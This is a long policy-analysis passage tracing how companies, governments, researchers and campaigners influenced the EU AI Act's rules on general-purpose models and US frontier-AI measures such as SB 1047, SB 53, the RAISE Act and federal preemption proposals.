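The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and included no specific rules for general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts how the Council, where national governments negotiate, then changed its position. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, the next chair, proposed extending some of the high-risk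 duties to general-purpose systems. The Council kept that idea in the version it adopted in December 2022, but left the details for the Commission to settle later.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes the postponement to lobbying by American technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a particular use. The claim passes the hoop test, since the companies had been asking for this beforehand. But *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes it to growing disagreement among the governments, which a vague text kept from becoming a clash. Either explanation would account for the text, so the text isn't evidence for one over the other.

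OpenAI released ChatGPT days before the Council adopted its position. The European Parliament had not finished its own version, so it could still react. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work, proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 67 meetings on AI between members of the Parliament and lobbyists that month, more than in any other month that year. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

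By June the Parliament had dropped the automatic high-risk label, as the companies had asked. Microsoft had told the Commission in March that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument before ChatGPT came out. However, Axel Voss, a German member from the Parliament's largest group, was also criticising the label, and the label's supporters had reason to accommodate him. The replacement, which the companies had not wanted, placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models". They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and, for models that generate content, publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

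The clearest match in wording from this period is with a 2021 paper by Stanford researchers, which introduced the term "foundation model" for models "trained on broad data" that "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks". The Parliament's definition, which Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) quotes, refers to "broad data at scale" and "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The Stanford definition also mentioned "self-supervision at scale", which means training on unlabelled data. That phrase is missing from the Parliament's definition but appears in the negotiators' drafts of late 2023, so someone probably went back to the Stanford paper or to a text based on it.

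This is very strong evidence that lawmakers used Stanford's definition. It is weaker evidence of influence, because lawmakers who wanted to regulate the model behind ChatGPT would have found some other definition without it. Still, academics supplied much of the wording that determines which models the law covers, even though Corporate Europe Observatory found that only one of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 was with academics or research institutes.

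### The revolt of November 2023

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering a second, stricter set of duties for the most capable models. The press reported this on 17 October, but a Microsoft paper dated 13 October already argued for "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge, and it probably did. This doesn't show that Microsoft came up with the stricter duties, because a company reacting to a leaked plan would have written the same paper.

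Google disagreed with Microsoft. In September it had asked for rules only on the most capable models, and only when companies used them for high-risk purposes. Days after Microsoft's paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the stricter level altogether. The final law satisfied neither company, since it sets duties for every general-purpose model and more for the most capable ones.

On 10 November France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10% at most. The three countries needed only one more government to block the law.

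France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that governments would introduce penalties only after systematic breaches and a study of the problem. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* adds that companies would publish technical data sheets about their models, and that the plan followed principles the G7 had agreed. One Parliament official called the three countries' paper "a declaration of war".

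France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that May, had raised €105 million within four weeks. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reports that its lobbying was led by a cofounder, Cédric O, who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the previous year. O had written that the Parliament's rules would in practice ban European language models, and he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies opposing the rules. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, a model developer with money from the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch.

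France's record offers a test of Mistral's influence. If Mistral changed the government's mind, French policy should have shifted after May 2023, and it apparently did. Before Mistral existed, France had chaired the Council and proposed duties for general-purpose AI. By November 2023, it was objecting to rules for the models themselves.

The shift was smaller than it looks. As chair, France had to broker a compromise, so its 2022 text may not have reflected its own preference. That text covered general-purpose systems when people used them for high-risk purposes, and in 2023 France still wanted to regulate systems and their uses. France also had its own reason to want a domestic AI industry. Mistral may have persuaded officials that the Parliament's rules threatened that aim, but showing this would require evidence such as a company memo whose wording reappears in the three governments' paper.

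Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses*, which presents research by three campaign groups, goes much further and says that Mistral and Aleph Alpha captured the process together with the large American companies. The start-ups did have American ties. Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta, and Microsoft announced a partnership with the company in February 2024. But the result is hard to reconcile with capture, because the law imposed binding requirements on models even though the start-ups, Google and three governments had all opposed some or all of them.

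Scientists and campaigners responded quickly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former portfolio. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving out foundation models would be "a historic failure". But the Commission had already drafted a compromise with duties for powerful models, which Meyer described on 27 November. The letter therefore fails the hoop test as a cause of that compromise, although it may have made further resistance harder for Germany.

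### The rules in the final deal

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

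Two drafts show how negotiators arrived at these rules: an annex to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, and the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from about 6 December. A dash in the table means that the drafts and lobbying papers name nobody.

| Provision | Who asked for it | Who opposed it | What the documents show |
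|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on computing power | AI governance researchers | Google, which opposed any stricter level | The figure fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in about a week |
| No duty to involve independent experts | Microsoft and, in part, the US government | The Parliament | The requests came before the duty disappeared |
| Summary of training content | The Parliament and the creative industries | Google, Microsoft and Meta | The duty is in both drafts |
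| Lighter duties for open-source models | France, for companies such as Mistral, and the German nonprofit LAION | – | A question to governments in the first draft became a clause in the second |
| Codes of practice as a way to comply | France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes instead of binding duties | The Parliament, which refused to rely on codes alone | Codes were in the first draft, about ten days after the three governments' paper |

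*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of a computing threshold to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. It also cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as an example. That paper had authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as independent researchers, so it belongs in the mixed group. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number. Either the paper or the order could explain the figure in the first draft.

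Neither explains why the threshold was set at 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market, so the companies had no reason to want a lower one, and in 2025 industry lobbyists were asking for one higher than 10^25. The change most likely came from the Parliament's negotiators, who thought the compromise was too weak, but the drafts don't record who proposed it. If so, researchers supplied the type of test, and lawmakers pursuing their own aims chose the number.

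The removal of the duty to involve independent experts is the best evidence of the companies' influence. Before the duty was dropped, Microsoft had asked governments to "remove references to independent experts", and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. But the three governments' hostility to any rules for models would also explain the change, and a deletion leaves no wording that researchers could match to a company's proposals. Independent scientists did gain a power in the final deal, which lets a panel of them alert the EU's new AI Office that a model poses systemic risk, even if it falls below the threshold.

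The companies failed to remove the requirement for a summary of training content. Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", and Meta said the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table of the competing texts, with its own suggested wording in a fourth column. Such detailed lobbying can still shape many small clauses. The creative industries' support for the summary helps explain why the requirement survived, and independent AI scientists may have played no part.

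Both camps wanted the open-source clause. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Macron lobbied openly for exemptions that would help Mistral, while LAION, which publishes free training data for researchers, campaigned for open-source AI. The codes of practice most closely match the governments' own aims, though Mistral and Aleph Alpha may have contributed. The three governments did not get their main demand, since the duties are binding, but companies can show compliance by following a code.

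Academics also had complaints about the deal. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) congratulated the lawmakers but criticised the treatment of general-purpose and open-source models.

The second draft credits "international approaches" with identifying risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and models that make copies of themselves. Much of this list matches the G7's code of conduct of October 2023, which repeats phrases from voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House that July. The copied wording shows that the companies' commitments reached European law, but not that the companies chose the list. They had negotiated the commitments with American officials, and scientists had been warning about several of the same dangers.

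### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 outside experts to lead four working groups and draft it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The vice-chairs of other groups included two researchers who had helped to supply the Act's concepts: Rishi Bommasani, first author of the Stanford paper on foundation models, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

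But not all the chairs were scientists; one was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

The chairs wrote the text, but the Commission and a board of national governments had to approve it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and lobbying papers to argue that model developers had a structural advantage. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only the developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. About half of the companies invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

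The other participants had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Some told the two groups that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

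The Commission rejected the criticism. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the developers' workshops, although there is a reasonable case for holding them because developers know what tests are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers.

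Companies could also reach the Commission without going through the chairs. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, allege that the Commission met privately with leading American companies near the end of the drafting and showed the latest text only to them. The allegation is worth taking seriously because Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, but the article cites no document for it.

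The companies' greatest leverage was that signing the code was voluntary. If the leading developers had refused, the Commission's project would have looked like a failure. Chairs who knew this could have softened a clause without any company asking. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and it never did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral eventually signed.

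The consultants who helped run the process were the subject of a separate complaint. All three organisations in the consortium had commercial ties to model developers, and Wavestone, which led it, had won a Microsoft partner award. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs noticed but not control over the text.

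### Discrimination and copyright through the drafts

The second draft of the code, from December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this risk to be made optional. The third draft, from March 2025, made that change. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers still have to consider other risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide whether those are systemic.

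The hypothesis that the companies influenced the change passes the hoop test, because their request came first. The identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it is weaker evidence that they influenced the chairs. A match between their papers and the chairs' new text would be smoking-gun evidence.

There was also a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, so discrimination may not qualify, because small, old models can discriminate too. Soon after the 2023 deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had asked whether this definition would exclude risks already known from smaller models. But the Act's introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks, and eight current and former members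 of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to protest the change. It is therefore plausible that the companies influenced the change, but also that the chairs chose it themselves, since some of them had spent years warning about the risks that stayed on the list.

Early drafts of the code required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the code's copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the final code has no separate measure on them.

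Here the builders' explanation is stronger. The text moved toward their request twice, authors' and publishers' groups wanted the opposite, and the scientists who chaired the work on safety had no obvious reason to favour the change. But the Commission's aims had also shifted. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would create no "extra burden". She spoke a week after Meta and Google had criticised the draft, so company pressure may have contributed to her promise.

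The industry did not publicly treat the final text as a victory. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement released on the day of publication, CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden". A lobby group has an incentive to keep complaining, so this is weak evidence that its members lost.

### The delay and the simplification package

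On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission, Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after negotiating overnight. The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, which left only the Council's formal approval (Council of the EU, 2026).

The main change postpones the rules for high-risk uses, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The other main changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026), are a new timetable for marking AI-generated content, a ban on using generative AI to create certain harmful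 content, and an exception for industrial AI that EU machinery law already covers.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's requests. CCIA and DigitalEurope, another trade association, both wanted a delay until at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance became available. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. Google wanted developers of any AI system or general-purpose model to be allowed to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the Commission proposed extending that permission well beyond high-risk systems.

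These matches pass the hoop test, but the two groups were looking for them. They also compared the requests with the Commission's proposal, which changed during the negotiations. For example, the final delay has fixed dates, so it will not automatically get longer if the standards are late. A practical problem can also explain much of the delay. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that many people already considered the August 2026 deadline unrealistic when the Commission made its proposal.

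The Commission had also been moving in this direction before the companies sent these papers. By February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was calling for Europe to lead in AI, and the Commission had dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. National governments had similar aims. In its press release on the deal, *AI*, the Council of the EU praised the deal for cutting companies' administrative costs. Governments' own aims and a missed timetable are enough to explain some delay, but industry's requests may have affected its length, and years of lobbying may have helped shape those aims.

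Meta did not get the pause it wanted. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and none of the main changes Wilson Sonsini lists suspends them. The companies that build the models gained less from the delay than the employers, banks and manufacturers that use AI for high-risk purposes, although companies such as Google and Microsoft also sell systems for those uses.

The machinery exception has the clearest sponsor, Siemens, which is a German engineering company rather than an AI developer. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talls stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Siemens wanted to end "double regulation" and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed lighter rules for industrial AI. Benifei, still one of the Parliament's negotiators, warned that moving every industrial sector out of the Act's common framework would create 12 separate sets of rules. The deal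 exempted only machinery, so Merz and Siemens got part of what they wanted. Their public statements cannot show whether Merz was acting for Siemens or for an economy that depends on hundreds of manufacturers like it.

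## Tracing frontier AI provisions in the United States

The first American rule on frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time, began in Washington, D.C., but influence is easier to trace in California. State legislatures publish every amended version of a bill, so a researcher can date a change to within days and compare it with the letters legislators had received by then. The White House, by contrast, drafts executive orders in private, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

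### The duty to report large training runs

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and report the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

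People from several camps had already suggested singling out models by computing power. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended regulating access to computing power. The next month Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed international oversight of AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. In July the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper gave 10^26 as an example threshold. The matching number makes that paper the most likely source. But 10^26 was also the lowest power of ten above every model then on the market, so officials who wanted to cover only future models could have chosen it on their own.

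The content of the reports is easier to explain, because it resembles what seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023. They had agreed to test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and protect unreleased weights, and the order made testing and the security of weights the main subjects of the reports. The threshold didn't come from these voluntary commitments, which set none and applied to models more powerful than the best of that time. The commitments are also weak evidence that the companies wanted a legal duty, since White House officials had negotiated them and may already have been planning to make parts of them compulsory.

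The think tank RAND had the most direct access to the drafting. Senate Commerce Committee Republicans (2024) alleged in a September 2024 letter to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, that RAND had an "outsized role" in writing the order, especially section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping to draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) repeats a Politico report that RAND's role was larger than that, and stresses its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to technology billionaires.

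RAND and its critics agree that it took part, so it clearly had access. Showing that it wrote the reporting duty would require comparing a RAND memo with the order, but no such memo is public. RAND is also hard to classify because Matheny, its chief executive, worked in Biden's White House until 2022 and, for part of 2023, was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Under the coding rule for people, he belongs in the mixed group.

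The reporting duty never became a permanent regulation. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finish it. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* describes rules the Biden administration was preparing that would require companies to disclose a model's computing power, who owns its training data and their safety testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* had warned that a new administration or a court might end the duty.

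President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so in December 2023, within weeks of Biden signing it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise the following July. Party politics is enough to explain the revocation. Investors and companies that disliked the order may have encouraged the promise, but the public record doesn't show that they caused it. By June 2026, Quartz (2026) reports, Trump had signed a weaker order that asked companies to give the government access to new models before release, but did not require it.

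### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

The 10^26 threshold remained in use in California after Biden's order was revoked. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which used the same figure and later added a training cost of more than $100 million. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and SB 1047's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement of May 2023. Campaigners therefore helped shape the text before the companies could respond to it.

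The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test their models, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* calls one of the bill's most controversial requirements. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

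In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate the risks of frontier AI instead. Scientists and executives also disagreed among themselves. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm university research and open models, while Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it.

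Anthropic took a position between them. On 23 July it wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it, and on 15 August they made several of the changes it wanted:

- **Lawsuits before any harm:** Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after a disaster, not to penalise companies beforehand for poor precautions. The amended bill limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.
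- **A new regulator:** Anthropic wanted to remove a planned Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed it but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models.
- **Checks on cloud customers:** Anthropic wanted to drop a duty on cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The duty stayed.

This is some of the best evidence in AI policy of a developer's influence. The letter is public, it came before the changes, and Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. He had a reason to publicize this, since a developer's approval made the bill look moderate, and other opponents were also pressing for a weaker bill. Still, no other company had so publicly made these changes a condition of its support.

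The amendments also weakened the standard that developers had to meet, from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the bill did not explicitly require companies to report how dangerous a model was both before and after they added safeguards, but the smaller board could still have added that requirement through its guidance. Researchers who compared only the text of the bill with the companies' requests would miss powers like this one.

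Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits would "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by size, although small specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

The veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta what they wanted, so all three would receive the highest score for preference attainment. But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology, and wrote that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have wanted to protect that industry even without any company persuading him.

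### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise him on better rules. One was Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean who had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state judge who led a think tank. Newsom presented them as experts, but Li and Chayes belong in the mixed group. The three included none of the scientists who had led the campaign for the bill.

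The group published a draft in March 2025 and asked for comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final version, records more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Academics therefore had a much larger share of the comments than of ministers' meetings in Britain. The group summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so outsiders can trace a request only if the commenter published it.

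LawAI, a legal research organisation, published comments in which it preferred thresholds based on computing power to thresholds based on the developer's characteristics, and wanted definitions that were easy to update. The law that followed uses both kinds of threshold and requires an annual review of its definitions. This partly matches LawAI's comments, which came early enough that they could have influenced the law, but annual reviews are common enough that the match is weak evidence that they did.

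The group's final report, published in June 2025, supported publishing safety information, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and third-party evaluation. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing service. On 9 July he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations.

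Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a proposal for a transparency law that resembled the new text. Publishing the proposal probably did not cause the change, because two days is very little time to draft legislation. Anthropic could have shown Wiener its ideas privately, or Anthropic and Wiener could both have used the group's report. The report is the better explanation because it had been public for three weeks and Wiener cited it.

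Company practice may have shaped both documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so experts who recommended transparency were partly recommending that the law require what those companies did. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this as a way for companies to set the agenda. Comparing drafts would not detect such influence, because safety frameworks were already an accepted idea before anyone drafted SB 53.

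In September, legislators also removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

The table compares the final texts of the two bills. A dash means that no person or company discussed here took a prominent position on that element.

| Element | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Prominent supporters | Who wanted it dropped or weakened |
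|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Duty to take reasonable care, with penalties for serious harm | No such duty; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | OpenAI, Google, Meta and, in part, Anthropic |
| Shutdown capability | Needed before training begins | None | Wiener and the bill's sponsors | Li, Meta |
| Testing | Tests before release, and yearly outside audits from 2026 | Companies publish summaries of their own assessments; no outside audits | Wiener and the bill's sponsors | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
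| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, the expert group | – |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The expert group, Anthropic | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on serious safety risks | Current and former AI company staff, Hinton, Bengio, Russell | – |

The entries for the scientists and for OpenAI, Google and Meta are approximate, because most of their letters supported or opposed SB 1047 as a whole. The exception is whistleblower protection, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to warn the public about risks.

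The provisions that survived make companies disclose information or protect people who disclose it. Those that were dropped would have let the state or an outside auditor judge whether a company had been careful enough. This pattern fits the builders' explanation well, and fits Anthropic's position best. But Newsom had already vetoed one bill and Wiener needed his signature, so Wiener would probably have dropped liability and the shutdown duty even if no company had written to him again.

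### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hinton and Bengio supported it.

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to replace much of the RAISE Act's text with wording from California's SB 53. The changes removed the release ban, lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

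The copied wording is smoking-gun evidence that New York used California's law, but it doesn't show who persuaded Hochul to use it. She may have been responding to technology companies, which had lobbied for a weaker bill, or trying to avoid giving companies two conflicting sets of rules. In either case, California's expert group and the companies that had shaped SB 53 influenced New York's law, perhaps without contacting anyone there.

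OpenAI's position is particularly hard to record. The company welcomed the final law, but its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to a political committee that had begun campaigning against Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the bill. A coder would record OpenAI as a supporter based only on company statements, but probably as an opponent based on executives' donations.

Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. It revives an audit requirement from SB 1047 that California had twice failed to enact.

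Coin Insider lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the "disclosure-based" laws that Anthropic supported, although the audit that SB 315 requires is more demanding than disclosure. The Illinois audit requirement resembles the federal framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the framework would give developers six months to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would assign evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

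Anthropic's framework is unlikely to have caused the Illinois requirement, however. The state's legislators normally finish their main session at the end of May, so they had probably approved the bill before the framework came out. The Future of Life Institute had been recommending outside audits since April 2023, and Wiener had put them in SB 1047 in 2024. If Anthropic influenced the audits, it did so through earlier contact with legislators. The outsiders' influence explains the requirement at least as well. The requirement starts in 2028, which leaves the companies time to seek a federal law that would override it.

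### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in their responses to the AI Action Plan consultation in March 2025. In May, the House passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax and spending bill.

Anthropic opposed the freeze on state AI laws. Amodei criticized it in a New York Times essay on 5 June and proposed federal transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also campaigned against overriding state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

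Both Anthropic and Tegmark's group got what they wanted, but neither was essential. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected in defense of their states' power, and a senator from Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The near-unanimous vote also makes it implausible that one company's essay decided the result.

In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had championed the order. The order could not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

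By June 2026 members of Congress were proposing federal duties for AI companies in exchange for preempting state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

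Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does. If it had become law, a researcher who scored only the audits would have recorded a success for safety campaigners, even though some of them thought the whole package inadequate.

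Days later Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for preemption to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate areas such as child safety. Anthropic's full framework (2026) said that states should keep all their powers unless Congress passed a strong law, and that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI published a federal framework the same month. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), most commentators asked why OpenAI had written it. The institute's reviewer thought it more useful to ask what would make it work, and found that many of the framework's duties depended on steps the framework didn't mention.

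Anthropic's position became less clear in October, when the company proposed the federal bill that would have overridden state laws and then partly backed away from it. Congress did not adopt that bill or any other. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills the month before, and that Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". The midterm elections in November brought in members who wanted stricter rules. But any law would still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

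### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his most detailed request yet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress to base a law on five principles:

- **Risk assessments:** Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it.
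- **Testing and auditing:** The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block a release or further training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- **A speed limit:** Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
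- **Pacing:** A company could not train or release a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei argues for legislation because voluntary restraint binds only the companies that choose it. Anthropic has begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for all companies.

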